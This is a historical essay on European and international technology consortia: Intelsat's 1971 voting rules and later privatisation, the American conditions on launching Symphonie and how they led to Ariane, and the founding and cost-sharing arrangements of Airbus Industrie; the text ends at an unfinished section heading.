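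Members' votes changed each year with their traffic, without a new conference. The main exception was domestic traffic, which usually counted towards a member's share of the costs but not towards its votes, unless it crossed the sea, foreign territory, or an exceptional natural barrier.

Each signatory whose share reached a minimum had its own Governor. The Meeting of Signatories adjusted that minimum each year to keep the number of Governors at about twenty. Smaller signatories could combine their shares to reach the minimum. Any five or more signatories from the same region could also claim a seat together, whatever their combined share, up to five such seats worldwide.

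### How the 40 per cent cap worked

No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Under Article IX, which JAXA's *Article IX* reproduces on the Japanese space agency's website, the excess went to the other Governors in equal parts. Suppose that 21 Governors sit on the Board and that A represents a country with 52 per cent of the traffic:

| Governor | Votes before the cap | Votes after the cap |
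|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 10.6 |
| C | 6 | 6.6 |
| D | 4 | 4.6 |
| E | 4 | 4.6 |
| Each of 16 others | 1.5 | 2.1 |

A loses 12 votes and each of the other twenty Governors gains 0.6. Those with the fewest votes gain the most in proportion, at 40 per cent, while B gains only 6 per cent.

The Board had to try for unanimity. If it failed, it could pass a substantive decision in either of two ways, one of which required approval from at least four Governors with two-thirds of the votes. With its own votes capped at 40 percent, A would need another 26.7 percent. B, C, D and E together have only 26.4 percent, so A would also need one of the small members. Without the cap, A could have carried the decision with B, C and any fourth Governor.

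The second way to pass a decision was for all but three Governors to approve it, however few votes they had. In the example, that means eighteen Governors. The Governors other than A have only 60 votes between them, too few for the first way, but any eighteen of them can pass a decision over A's objection. A can block it only if at least three others also refuse. Even A, B and C together, with 57.2 of the 100 votes, cannot stop the other eighteen.

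Under the 1964 rules, the United States alone could block any decision. After 1973 it needed three allies to block one, and it could no longer pass one by itself. A similar rule applied to attendance, so a large member could not paralyse the Board by staying away.

An amendment to the treaty needed the Assembly's approval and then ratification, either by two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the shares or by 85 per cent of the states whatever their shares. With 80 members in Intelsat, the United States could have blocked the first kind of ratification by itself while it held more than a third of the shares, but it would have needed twelve other states to block the second.

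The cap soon stopped mattering because traffic grew elsewhere and the American share fell, reaching about a quarter by the mid-1980s. The rule that let a very broad majority overrule a few large members continued to matter.

### Other terms that changed

Unlike the 1964 agreement, the 1971 agreement gave a departing signatory its share of the net assets, less what it owed, usually paid over the years in which the remaining members would get their capital back. This made leaving much less costly and strengthened the position of any member considering a rival system.

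The members also widened the use of inventions from Intelsat contracts beyond Intelsat's own system. A firm in a member country could now use them for any other purpose on fair terms agreed with the owner, normally the contractor. For example, a French company could pay to use an Intelsat design in a French satellite.

Contracts still went to the best bid. For cases where several bids were equally good, the members replaced the old rule of spreading contracts in proportion to quotas with the aim of encouraging worldwide competition. Governments that had hoped for a guaranteed share of the work got less than they had in 1964, at least on paper.

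### Comsat hands over the controls

From February 1973, Comsat worked for Intelsat under a contract that paid its costs and a fixed annual fee. It still planned the satellites, compared the bids, negotiated the large contracts, arranged the launches and ran the control centre. A Secretary General on Intelsat's own staff took over the accounts, the calculation of shares and most of the paperwork. This official could watch Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them.

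The Board then had to study how to manage the system permanently, with advice from at least three consulting firms in different parts of the world. A Director General had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of its contract. Intelsat's own staff had to be running the organisation by February 1979, and they met that deadline.

The engineers now worked for a Director General appointed by the Board, and Comsat was simply the largest investor. The break with Comsat was gradual, however. The treaty required the Director General to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable", which Washburn explained was meant to keep Comsat involved for a long time. Richard Colino, who was Director General when Seavey interviewed him in 1985, had once coordinated Comsat's positions on the Interim Committee.

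### The duty to consult about rivals

The treaty's preamble set the aim of a single global system, but Article XIV allowed separate ones. Under paragraph (d), a member planning a separate satellite system for international public traffic had to consult the Assembly, through the Board. The Assembly would consider whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", which the treaty did not define. Systems solely for national security were exempt, and purely domestic ones needed only a technical check by the Board.

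Washburn recalled a long argument over whether to punish members that ignored the Assembly's findings. The delegates eventually made the findings recommendations, so a member that went against them would annoy the others but keep its membership.

The Assembly appears never to have made a finding of significant economic harm. This required two-thirds of the governments voting, and many had reason to be lenient because they wanted to keep the same option for themselves. Each new system was also small compared with Intelsat, whose traffic was growing every year, so it was hard to prove that any one of them would do serious damage.

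Arab governments founded a regional system, Arabsat, in 1976. European telephone authorities founded another, Eutelsat, in 1977 and had their own satellites from 1983. Many of Eutelsat's owners also had shares in Intelsat, and some had Governors on Intelsat's Board, so they were being asked to protect one of their investments from another.

Intersputnik, which had worried the Americans most, turned out to be a minor competitor. The Soviet Union founded it in Moscow in November 1971 with Cuba, Mongolia and six Eastern European allies. Each member had one vote, but the organisation was closely tied to Soviet satellites and drew few countries away from Intelsat. China joined Intelsat in 1977, communist Vietnam chose in 1978 to keep its membership, and the Soviet Union itself used Intelsat's satellites without joining. Intersputnik still exists and has 25 members.

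### The Americans change their policy

The United States, which had created the single system, also made the decision that damaged it most. In November 1984, President Reagan determined that private international satellite systems were in the national interest, and in 1985 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the first of them.

One applicant was PanAmSat, which Rene Anselmo founded in 1984 after struggling to get reasonably priced satellite transmission for his Spanish-language television network. He paid for the project himself, and the company launched its first satellite in 1988.

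The US government tried to shield Intelsat by barring private operators from connecting to the public telephone network. They could sell private links to a bank or a broadcaster but could not carry ordinary calls. Washburn, by then an FCC commissioner for eight years, said the State and Commerce Departments insisted on this limit because they valued Intelsat for foreign policy and defence. He called it a safety net made of cheesecloth, because nobody could monitor it and companies that had spent millions on satellites would come back to ask for relief. He was right, and the government removed the restriction in stages during the 1990s.

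Washburn was campaigning against the private systems when he gave the interview, so he was not a neutral source. He claimed that the FCC had authorised eight times as much capacity as the market needed, but admitted that the prospect of competition alone had led Intelsat to offer more services and cut its rates. Users had evidently been paying more than they needed to.

### One price for every route

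Intelsat was especially exposed to competition because Article V required it to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of use. A busy circuit from New York to London cost much less per call than a circuit to a small African or Pacific state that carried few calls. Because Intelsat charged the same rate for both, the busy routes helped to pay for the quiet ones.

Suppose a system costs $100 million a year, nearly all fixed, and sells 10,000 circuits at a uniform price, 8,000 of them on busy routes. Each circuit must bring in $10,000. If a competitor that serves only the busy routes takes half of that traffic, 6,000 circuits remain, and each must bring in almost $16,700. At that price, more customers on the busy routes leave. To escape this, the system can cut its costs, find new customers, or abandon the uniform price, which would make the countries on the quiet routes pay more.

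Malaysia's delegate had described this danger in 1969 with regional satellites in mind, but cable turned out to be the stronger competitor. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 telephone calls at once, more than 160 times as many as Early Bird. Fibre also avoided the quarter-second satellite delay that AT&T had complained about in the 1960s.

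Washburn had predicted in 1985 that fibre would hurt Intelsat more than private satellites would, partly because cable operators could connect freely to the public network. Article XIV(d) did not protect Intelsat from cables because it applied only to satellite systems. A member could lay a cable beside Intelsat's busiest route without consulting anyone, and many of the telephone companies that owned shares in Intelsat also owned shares in the cables. Satellites remained useful for television and for places cables did not reach, but the calls between rich countries that had supported the uniform price moved to undersea cables.

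### Privatisation

By the 1990s, Intelsat's private competitors also objected to its exemption from national income taxes in its member states, its legal immunities, and its partial ownership by the telephone authorities that decided which satellite companies could enter their markets. Intelsat's managers, meanwhile, found it hard to compete because major decisions had to go through a large Board and sometimes an assembly of more than 140 governments.

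In 1998, Intelsat transferred five of its 24 satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies, as a first step towards privatisation. The Assembly decided in principle in 1999 to privatise the rest. In March 2000, the United States enacted the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act, which set a deadline of April 2001 and required the FCC to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market if it did not privatise in a way that promoted competition. The United States no longer had enough votes to control the Board's decisions, but it could still set the terms of privatisation because it was Intelsat's host and largest market.

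Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001, and the signatories exchanged their investment shares for shares in it. The old organisation survived as a small intergovernmental body based in Washington, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which has 149 member states and no satellites. Its job is to make sure that the company keeps its privatisation promises to maintain worldwide coverage, give access without discrimination, and serve countries that depended on its satellites. Customers in poor or thinly served countries could sign contracts that protected them from price rises until 2013.

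Private equity firms bought Intelsat in 2005. Intelsat bought PanAmSat in 2006, and another group of investors bought Intelsat in 2008, largely with borrowed money. It filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2020 and came out in 2022 with its debt roughly halved. SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, bought it for 3.1 billion dollars in July 2025. SES had started in 1985 with the support of the Luxembourg government, a member of Intelsat since the 1970s, and had already bought New Skies.

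### Failure, or a job finished

Intelsat succeeded at its main task. It brought satellite links to countries that no private company would have served in the 1960s, even as its members' traffic, finances and politics changed a great deal. The 1971 rules also succeeded in sharing power. Votes shifted each year with traffic, the United States went from a majority to a minority without a crisis, and Washburn said in 1985 that nobody had asked for an amendment. Intelsat's later bankruptcy is poor evidence against the consortium, because private owners ran up most of the debt after the consortium had ended.

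The case for calling Intelsat a failure is that its members did not keep the single global network they had wanted, one that all countries owned and that profitable routes helped to pay for. Fibre would have weakened the uniform price anyway, but some members sped this up by building rival systems, and the voting rules gave the others no way to stop them. Intelsat both adjusted and shrank, which fits well with Lipscy's theory that an institution has to do one or the other when its members can go elsewhere.

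Poorer countries had the most to lose from privatisation, and they could have blocked it, because it needed a two-thirds vote in the Assembly, where they had far more votes than the rich countries. But blocking it would have left them owning part of an organisation with restricted access to its largest market and a shrinking share of the traffic that had kept their prices down.

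## Symphonie, Ariane and the price of a refused launch

While Intelsat's members were still negotiating their permanent agreement, two of them, France and West Germany, were building a satellite that could compete with Intelsat. In June 1967 they had merged their separate plans for communications satellites into one project, Symphonie. They could build the satellite but could not launch it, and they were counting on a rocket that Europe was developing jointly. When that rocket failed, they had to ask the United States for a launch. The American terms strengthened the case for Ariane, the rocket that later gave Europe its own way into orbit.

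### A satellite with two purposes

France and Germany split Symphonie's costs and contracts equally, apart from 4 per cent that Belgium took. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), the equal split delayed the work because the governments had to reassign tasks several times to keep the balance. They also added two German electronics firms to the winning group of companies so that Germany would have an equal share of the electronics work. By 1970 the expected cost had risen from 40 million dollars to almost 130 million, and the first launch had slipped from 1969 to 1973.

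The satellite could relay two television channels or several hundred telephone calls between Europe, Africa, the Near East and parts of the Americas. France and Germany at first called it purely experimental, hoping this would qualify it for American technical help. Within months French officials were saying unofficially that it was the first stage of a working system, and by 1969 they were asking how the United States would react if Symphonie carried calls for African countries. The two governments also wanted their firms to learn enough to win more Intelsat contracts. Firms outside the United States had no part in Intelsat's first satellite, but they won at least 28 per cent of the work on the fourth generation.

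The United States had anticipated this, and in September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive barring government agencies from giving foreign countries help that would significantly encourage separate communications satellite systems.

### Europa, a rocket without a chief engineer

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was developing a rocket called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, which it had originally designed as a missile, France the second and Germany the third. As ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009) notes, the British stage worked on every flight and the failures came from the stages above it. ELDO tried four times to put a payload into orbit:

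| Date | Launch site | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| November 1968 | Woomera, Australia | The third stage stopped five seconds after ignition |
| July 1969 | Woomera | The third stage failed because of an electrical fault |
| June 1970 | Woomera | The nose cover stayed on and a valve leaked, leaving the rocket about 10 per cent too slow |
| November 1971 | Kourou, French Guiana | The guidance computer failed and the rocket broke up after two and a half minutes |

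General Robert Aubinière, the head of the French space agency CNES, led the inquiry into the last failure. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, trace the problems he found to ELDO's founding bargain. The member states had insisted that their own national agencies place the contracts, so ELDO's staff had little technical authority over the firms, which treated them as bureaucrats. Two companies had each built part of the third stage's electrical system, and the wiring between the two parts broke elementary rules, such as keeping strong and weak signals apart. Nobody took responsibility for the wiring, not even the firm formally in charge of the stage. The fault arose because nobody had the power to inspect the whole rocket and order changes. It had little to do with mixing nationalities, since both companies were German.

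Aubinière thought Europa could fly again in the summer of 1973 if ELDO's staff got that power and some more money. But members had also found ways to avoid paying. In December 1968 Britain and Italy refused to approve the budget, arguing that a revised plan counted as a new programme, which the treaty allowed them to decline. ELDO had to release its funds one month at a time until the following spring, when the other members let both countries pay less. In April 1973 France and Germany agreed to stop the Europa programme while the next rocket was on its way to Kourou.

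### What the Americans actually demanded

The United States first offered launches as part of a larger deal. In September 1970 it told a European delegation that it would make a general promise to launch European satellites if Europe paid about a tenth of the cost of the new Space Shuttle, or a billion dollars. The promise covered any peaceful use consistent with international agreements, including Intelsat's rule against economically harmful competition. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, confirmed in October that the United States would launch a regional system unless Intelsat's members found against it, even if the United States had voted against the system.

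Comsat, Intelsat's largest investor, objected, and in January 1971 Johnson adopted a stricter test that protected Intelsat from competition. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, he told Comsat's president that the Europeans would now have to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly that their system was harmless, and that failing to do so would count as a finding against them. If 80 governments voted, Europe had previously needed 27 friendly votes to prevent an adverse finding. Now it needed 54 votes in favour, and Johnson saw only "the remotest possibility" of winning that many against American opposition. He added in a covering note that he had used the wording Comsat sent him, with slight revisions.

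Some American officials worried that the launch promise was still too generous. While the State Department was drafting a paper for President Nixon on the negotiations, an official named Rein complained that it avoided the main issue. An editorial note to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* quotes his objection that Nixon had to decide how far launch guarantees could be allowed to endanger Intelsat's finances.

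According to Krige and Russo, NASA replied in September 1972 that it would launch Symphonie without further conditions if the project was purely experimental. If France and Germany wanted the option of commercial use, they would need clearance under the American reading of the Intelsat rules. In effect, the United States would launch any system that either it or two-thirds of Intelsat's members supported. When French and German negotiators went to Washington early in 1973 to discuss the terms, the German negotiator, Herman Strub, wrote "Es ist schwer!" (it's tough) in the margin of the American document.

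France and West Germany had little to bargain with after the Europa rocket programme ended. They and the United States agreed on the launch terms in an exchange of notes, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974), on 21 and 24 June 1974. American rockets launched the two satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes a condition in the contract that limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian uses.

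European accounts often make this sound harsher. ArianeGroup's *The Genesis of Ariane 1*, the manufacturer's version, says the United States refused to launch the satellite without a "draconian non-compete clause". Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister who chaired the decisive European talks, recalled for ESA that the Americans wanted European satellites to work only over Europe. But Symphonie's antennas covered much of Africa, and the Americans launched it, though they restricted how its owners could use it. The restriction held France and Germany to their own original description of the project. For anyone hoping to sell telephone service, it had the same effect as a refusal, because the clearance needed to lift it depended on a vote the Americans expected to win.

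### France pays, and France decides

In September 1972, the month of NASA's answer, CNES published a plan for a French rocket. The rocket would reuse engines and other hardware from earlier programmes, and CNES expected it to cost far less than ELDO's planned successor to Europa. In December France offered to make the rocket a European project if France could lead the work and its partners paid about 40 per cent.

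Few of the governments wanted a rocket for its own sake. Germany preferred to build Spacelab, a laboratory to fly inside the Shuttle, and Britain wanted partners for a maritime satellite called Marots. Ministers settled all three projects in one night. Hanin took each delegation aside to find out the most it would pay. When the totals still fell short, the ministers assigned the gap to "Italy and others", although the Italian ambassador had no authority to commit his government. They signed at five in the morning on 1 August 1973. France took 62.5 per cent of the rocket, Germany about 53 per cent of Spacelab and Britain 56 per cent of Marots. Each also took a small share in the other two projects, though Britain's contribution to the rocket was only a token one.

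The treaty of 21 September 1973, *Arrangement entre certains Gouvernements européens et l'Organisation Européenne de Recherches Spatiales* (1973), sets out the final terms for Ariane and puts the direct cost of development at 2,060 million francs.

| Contributor | Share (%) | Millions of francs |
|---|---|---|
| France | 62.50 | 1,287.5 |
| West Germany | 20.12 | 414.5 |
| Belgium | 5.00 | 103.0 |
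| Netherlands | 2.00 | 41.2 |
| Spain | 2.00 | 41.2 |
| Italy | 1.74 | 35.8 |
| Switzerland | 1.20 | 24.7 |
| Sweden | 1.10 | 22.7 |
| Denmark | 0.50 | 10.3 |
| Non-signatories with a separate deal with France | 2.47 | 50.9 |
| Share still without a payer, guaranteed by France | 1.37 | 28.2 |

All the members would share the first 20 per cent of any overrun in proportion to these figures, and France alone would pay for anything between 20 and 35 per cent. Nobody could leave the programme, as Britain and Italy had left ELDO, until the overrun passed 35 per cent. If costs had risen by the full 35 per cent, or 721 million francs, France would have paid more than three-quarters of the increase. It also paid the salaries of the CNES project team.

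The treaty's voting rules did not give France control. Ordinary decisions of the programme's governing board needed a simple majority of the nine member states, each with one vote, so France could be outvoted even though it paid five-eighths of the cost. Annual budgets needed two-thirds of the states and two-thirds of the votes weighted by financial contribution. France also cast the weighted votes in the last two rows of the table, which brought its total to 66.34 per cent, just under two-thirds.

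France's real power came from CNES, which had design authority. CNES wrote the specifications, chose the firms, signed the contracts under its own rules and reported on progress. The board supervised it and could hear a member's complaint about its choice of firms. Aubinière had blamed Europa's failure on the lack of such an arrangement. The partners' rights mostly concerned the finished rocket. All of them could use it for their own satellites, and selling launches to outsiders needed the consent of two-thirds of the members. So the treaty didn't let France impose on its partners' customers the kind of condition that the Americans had imposed on Symphonie, although France did own the launch site.

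The first Ariane flew successfully on 24 December 1979. CNES and the manufacturers set up a company, Arianespace, to sell and operate the rocket. According to Via Satellite, firms held shares in proportion to the parts they supplied, and CNES was the largest shareholder, with 34 per cent. By the 1990s Ariane had more than half of the world's commercial launch market.

It is hard to tell how much central authority contributed to Ariane's success, because Ariane also had simpler technology and a government prepared to cover large overruns. But ELDO and Ariane both divided the work among their members' firms, so this cannot by itself explain why Europa failed.

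### Geographical return

Article X of the treaty reserved 80 per cent of the direct cost, or 1,648 million francs, for technologically interesting work, which CNES would share out in proportion to each member's contribution. Belgium paid 5 per cent, so its firms were due 82.4 million francs of this work. Firms competed for the remaining 412 million, which covered items such as buildings and consumables. If CNES could not find enough suitable work for Belgian firms, Belgium's contribution would shrink in proportion and France would make up any shortfall.

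The European Space Agency (ESA), which absorbed ELDO and its sister organisation for scientific satellites in 1975, made geographical return a general rule. The agency divides each country's share of the contracts by its share of the payments, giving less weight to routine work. If Belgium pays 5 per cent and its firms get 4 per cent, the ratio is 0.8, and ESA has to steer more contracts to Belgium until the ratio is close to 1.

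The rule makes it hard to replace a supplier. The Ariane treaty asked members to keep the division of work the same in production as in development, as far as possible. A Belgian firm that won its part in 1974 therefore had little reason to fear a cheaper rival in 1984, and the programme had to ship parts between countries whatever the cost. From 2008 NASA took the opposite approach, buying cargo flights to the space station at fixed prices and letting companies organise the work themselves. Bruegel's *Can Europe make its space launch industry competitive* argues that this approach gave firms a reason to cut costs, which they had lacked when NASA reimbursed whatever they spent.

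The usual defence of the rule is that governments would not pay without it. The history supports this only partly, because it shows what governments asked for when the rule was on offer, not how much they would have paid without it. Italy held up ELDO's budget in 1968 partly because it wanted compensation for a cancelled project in which its firms had a stake. Britain did not want a European rocket but still contributed £4 million to Ariane because British firms would supply the guidance system. Small countries also wanted the work for the skills it taught. When France cut the joint research budget in 1971, Sweden protested that a country without a large space programme of its own could learn those skills only through shared work.

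ESA has since begun to test that. For its European Launcher Challenge, it selected five rocket start-ups in July 2025 and then asked governments for the money, reversing the usual order. Most governments backed their own country's firms, so money and jobs stayed linked, but the firms had to compete first.

### Ariane 6 and the cost of staying independent

ESA's members decided in 2014 to develop Ariane 6, again with France as the largest contributor and with work divided according to what each member paid. The rocket was late, and its predecessor, Ariane 5, last flew in July 2023, a year before Ariane 6 was ready. In the meantime the European Commission paid the American company SpaceX 180 million euros to launch navigation satellites, as The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* reports. Fifty years after Symphonie, Europe was again buying American launches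 for satellites it regarded as strategic.

Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024. In 2025 the United States made 193 launches, China 93 and Europe seven. Geographical return can explain only a little of that gap, since SpaceX creates much of its own demand by launching thousands of its Starlink satellites and can spread its costs over them. Europe has no comparable customer, and in 2023 ESA's members agreed to subsidise Ariane 6 by up to 340 million euros a year. Governments that want an independent supply of a critical input must pay for it every year, even in years when a foreign supplier would have been willing to sell.

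### What the restriction gained and cost

The American condition worked immediately. France and Germany had no other rocket, and neither Symphonie satellite could carry commercial traffic. The condition stopped working about a decade later, in June 1983, when an Ariane launched the first satellite for the regional system Eutelsat. Europe no longer needed American permission to launch a competitor to Intelsat.

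The restriction was only one reason Europe built Ariane. France had launched its own small rockets since 1965, wanted independence for its own reasons, and had a design ready when NASA replied. Krige and Russo treat the episode as a crucial argument for people in Paris who already wanted that independence. Germany faced the same terms and concluded that a rocket cost too much for the few satellites the Americans were likely to turn away. A British minister had said in 1968 that the Americans would surely want some return on their investment in rockets. Europe built Ariane because France could supply most of the money and technology, and could win over the other governments by paying into projects they cared about more.

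American behaviour did make that government's case easier to argue. In December 1971 European governments agreed to buy European rockets that cost up to 125 per cent of the American price, and to drop that limit if the United States ever refused a launch. Meanwhile, the Shuttle offer that was supposed to make a European rocket unnecessary kept shrinking. At the start of 1972 Europe could have contributed to twelve parts of the programme, but by June the Americans were interested only in the laboratory.

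Johnson had written in 1971 that the United States would clearly prefer Europe to give up its own launcher, and that this would also help Comsat and Intelsat. In the same letter he set out the stricter test for launches, which gave Europeans who wanted a rocket a stronger reason to build one.

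## Airbus, from a partnership of national firms to one company

France could lead the Ariane programme because it was willing to pay five-eighths of the cost. No country was in a similar position to lead on European airliners. Britain had the best wing designers and engine makers, France had built a successful short-range jet, and West Germany had money and an industry it wanted to rebuild. These countries tried twice to build an airliner as near-equals. The first, Concorde, sold to only two airlines. The second grew into Airbus, which eventually matched Boeing and is the precedent behind recent calls for an "Airbus for AI".

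### Concorde's missing exit

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to develop Concorde, a supersonic airliner. The treaty (Foreign Office, *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, 1963) split the work, the spending and the income from sales equally between them, under a standing committee of officials. Its seven short articles set no limit on costs and no procedure for leaving.

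Two years later a new Labour government in London, facing a large trade deficit, wanted to stop. In public it said only that it had asked France for an "urgent review of the project" (Hansard, 1964). Ministers then found that the agreement was a full international treaty rather than a commercial contract, so France might claim heavy damages. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, an article on the episode, they were persuaded to carry on because cancelling would probably cost more.

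Another article, *Perfidious Albion?*, says a "non-cancellation clause" kept Britain in the project, but the treaty has no such clause. It has no break clause either, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1973). Britain stayed because the treaty set no price for leaving, so the government could only guess what an international court would award France. The two governments had expected to spend 150 to 170 million pounds on development but spent more than a billion.

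Equality between the partners also slowed the work. Georges Ville managed the Airbus programme for the French state and became the consortium's finance director in 1974. In his history *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), published by IRSEM, the French military's research institute, he recalls that the French and British administrations had to agree on the choice of equipment for Concorde, and that this put the French off doing the same again.

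### Britain leaves and its wings stay

In September 1967 France, Britain and West Germany signed an understanding on a short-range airliner with 250 to 300 seats. Sud Aviation, a French state company, would be lead contractor for the airframe, running the technical work and directing the other firms. Sud Aviation and Britain's Hawker Siddeley would each do 37.5 per cent of the airframe work, and Deutsche Airbus, a group of German firms, would do 25 per cent. Rolls-Royce would lead on the engine and do 75 per cent of the work on it. Britain accepted French leadership of the airframe in exchange for leadership of the engine.

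Unlike the Concorde treaty, the understanding covered only the design phase. The governments had until 30 June 1968 to decide whether to continue, and were to do so only if airlines had committed to enough orders, development would cost less than 1,800 million francs, and the aircraft would be 30 per cent cheaper to operate than a Boeing 727.

In 1968 the American manufacturer Lockheed chose another Rolls-Royce engine for its own large airliner. Rolls-Royce no longer needed Airbus and priced its engines accordingly. It asked about $1.54 million for the two engines on each Airbus and $1.64 million for the three on each Lockheed. Roger Béteille, the French engineer leading the design, quietly had a small team draw a 250-seat version that could use engines already under development for American airliners. The smaller aircraft saved the project but removed Britain's main reason for staying, and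 Britain withdrew on 10 April 1969.

Ville attributes Britain's withdrawal from Airbus to duplicity. *Perfidious Albion?* attributes it to Britain's weak finances and the cost of Concorde, which the government could not escape. The two explanations are compatible, since the government was short of money and dropped the project it was free to leave.

Hawker Siddeley, which was designing the wing, wanted to stay. The others looked for a replacement in France, Germany and the Netherlands but found nobody who could do the job in time, so the firm stayed as a subcontractor. It put in 151.7 million francs and West Germany paid the other 205 million, 57 per cent of the cost of developing a British wing. The firm kept its place, even though Britain had no vote, because the others could not replace its skill.

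### The Franco-German agreement

France and West Germany signed their own agreement on 29 May 1969, inside a mock-up of the fuselage at the Paris air show. The negotiators had settled it in three meetings that month because they wanted signatures before the French presidential election. Ville thinks the haste helped, because some terms broke the rules of the German audit office, which would have struck them out with more time to read them.

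The agreement left the design, the choice of suppliers and the division of work to the firms. Governments kept a say only over the choice of engine and the production contracts, and they handled both badly. German officials favoured Rolls-Royce, French officials favoured Pratt & Whitney, and the firms wanted General Electric. The governments settled on General Electric, with a Rolls-Royce alternative that nobody built. When the firms submitted the production contracts for approval in 1978, the governments never replied.

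Germany had held only a quarter of the airframe work in 1967, but it now insisted on equality with France. Its industry was too small to do an equal share, so it paid for work done elsewhere. The table shows how the partners planned to divide the 2,050 million francs of development spending, in 1968 prices.

| | Share paid (%) | Share of the work (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 43.00 | 37.29 |
| West Germany | 43.00 | 27.26 |
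| Netherlands | 6.60 | 3.96 |
| Britain (Hawker Siddeley) | 7.40 | 17.40 |
| Joint work, mostly in France | – | 5.41 |
| Other countries | – | 8.68 |

By the measure that ESA later used for geographical return, Germany's ratio was about 0.63. An early draft of the agreement had required a balance of work across the airframe and equipment together, but Ville persuaded the negotiators to remove that rule. He feared it would lead Sud Aviation to buy American equipment, because every order to a French supplier would have reduced Sud's own share of the work. Without the rule, French suppliers won about half of the equipment for the production aircraft and German suppliers a tenth.

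The states advanced the firms all the money for their share of development, and the firms repaid it only as aircraft sold. They owed 0.06 per cent of the total for each of the first 130 aircraft, 0.17 per cent for each of the next 20, and 0.35 per cent for each of the next 210. If Airbus had sold only 130 aircraft, the states would have recovered 7.8 per cent, or about 160 million francs. If it had sold 360, they would have recovered 84.7 per cent, and a levy on spare parts was to cover the rest. The states charged no interest, so taxpayers bore nearly all the risk of failure.

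### A partnership that nobody could leave

The firms founded Airbus Industrie on 18 December 1970 as a groupement d'intérêt économique (GIE), a French form of partnership. It needed no capital of its own, its members paid the taxes, and each member was liable for all of its debts. Because of this liability, the German government had to back Deutsche Airbus, which had capital of only 50 million marks, with a guarantee of 1,500 million. Aérospatiale, the successor to Sud Aviation, stalled because it was giving up the role of lead contractor. It gave way a month after the governments threatened to stop funding.

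Members' shares changed twice:

| From | France | West Germany | Spain | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | 50.0 | 50.0 | – | – |
| June 1972 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 4.2 | – |
| January 1979 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 4.2 | 20.0 |

Spain joined Airbus in exchange for orders. Its airline Iberia promised to take 30 aircraft, a twelfth of the planned 360, and the Spanish firm CASA received half that fraction, 4.2 per cent, as its share in Airbus. Iberia then signed for only four, with options on eight more, and cancelled two years later when Boeing made it an offer, but CASA kept its share.

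Britain rejoined Airbus on 1 January 1979 through the state-owned British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley. British Aerospace received a 20 per cent share and kept the work of building the wings. France and Germany each gave up ten percentage points, because the 1969 agreement required their shares to remain equal whoever else joined. British Aerospace accepted the partnership's existing contracts and its 1978 accounts as the starting point, and like the other members it became liable for all the partnership's debts. Britain did not have to commit its national airline to buying Airbus aircraft. British Airways ordered Boeings in the month the government decided to rejoin, and it bought no Airbus aircraft until the late 1990s.

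French law requires a GIE to decide everything unanimously unless its members write a lower threshold into their contract. At Airbus Industrie, a managing director appointed for five years could take everyday technical and commercial decisions without a unanimous vote, within limits set by a supervisory board. France and Germany each had five seats on the board, and Spain had one. If the board had settled everything by a simple majority of shares, Spain, with 4.2 per cent, would have decided every Franco-German dispute before 1979, which neither large partner would have accepted.

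The partners could stop the Airbus programme only if they all agreed. An official quoted in *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* said that on Concorde nothing could happen without the agreement of all the partners, but "With the Airbus, they all had to be unanimous to stop us." Like the Concorde treaty, the 1969 agreement had no withdrawal procedure, but this time the negotiators had left it out on purpose. Dissolving a GIE was also so complicated that nobody wanted to be the first to try. These obstacles kept Airbus going through the slump of the mid-1970s, when several people in the partner firms and governments wanted to close it. The difficulty of leaving had also kept two governments paying for Concorde. Such obstacles preserve bad projects just as well as good ones, so what partners learn before they commit matters a great deal. The Airbus partners had spent two years learning what airlines would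 buy.

### Prices without costs

Félix Kracht, the German who ran production, divided the aircraft into large sections and gave each to the partner best at making it. The French firm built the cockpit and the centre of the fuselage and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse. The Germans built most of the rest of the fuselage and fitted out the cabin, the British built the wings, and the Spanish built the horizontal tail. Each section came from a single partner with its wiring and pipes already installed, so final assembly took about 5 per cent of the working hours, compared with about 20 per cent at Boeing. The sections were too big for the roads to Toulouse, so Kracht, without asking his partners, bought a converted cargo plane for 17 million dollars to carry them.

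Paying for the sections was harder. On 22 May 1974 Air France paid 62 million francs for its first aircraft. Ville, three weeks into his job as finance director, sent all of it to Aérospatiale, which had spent far more than Deutsche Airbus on parts. Deutsche Airbus stopped funding the partnership in protest, and Aérospatiale then did the same. No money moved between Airbus Industrie and its partners for more than two years.

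None of the partners would disclose its accounts, so instead of pooling their real costs, they agreed that each would sell its sections to Airbus Industrie at a fixed price in dollars. Airbus Industrie would sell the aircraft and divide any profit or loss according to the members' shares.

Suppose an aircraft sells for 40 million dollars, and Airbus Industrie pays 15 million to outside suppliers and 24 million to the partners. British Aerospace receives 200,000 of the 1 million profit. If it agreed a price of 5 million for the wings and builds them for 4.5 million, it keeps another 500,000 without having to tell the other partners. This gave every partner a strong reason to cut costs once the price was fixed.

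The arrangement also gave the partners a reason to exaggerate their costs before prices were agreed. If British Aerospace talks the others into paying 5.5 million for the same wings, the joint profit falls by 500,000. British Aerospace bears a fifth of that loss, 100,000, so it gains 400,000 at its partners' expense. The committee of experts that negotiated the prices was known as the wise men's committee, though the French called it the liars' committee.

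### Why the partners stayed

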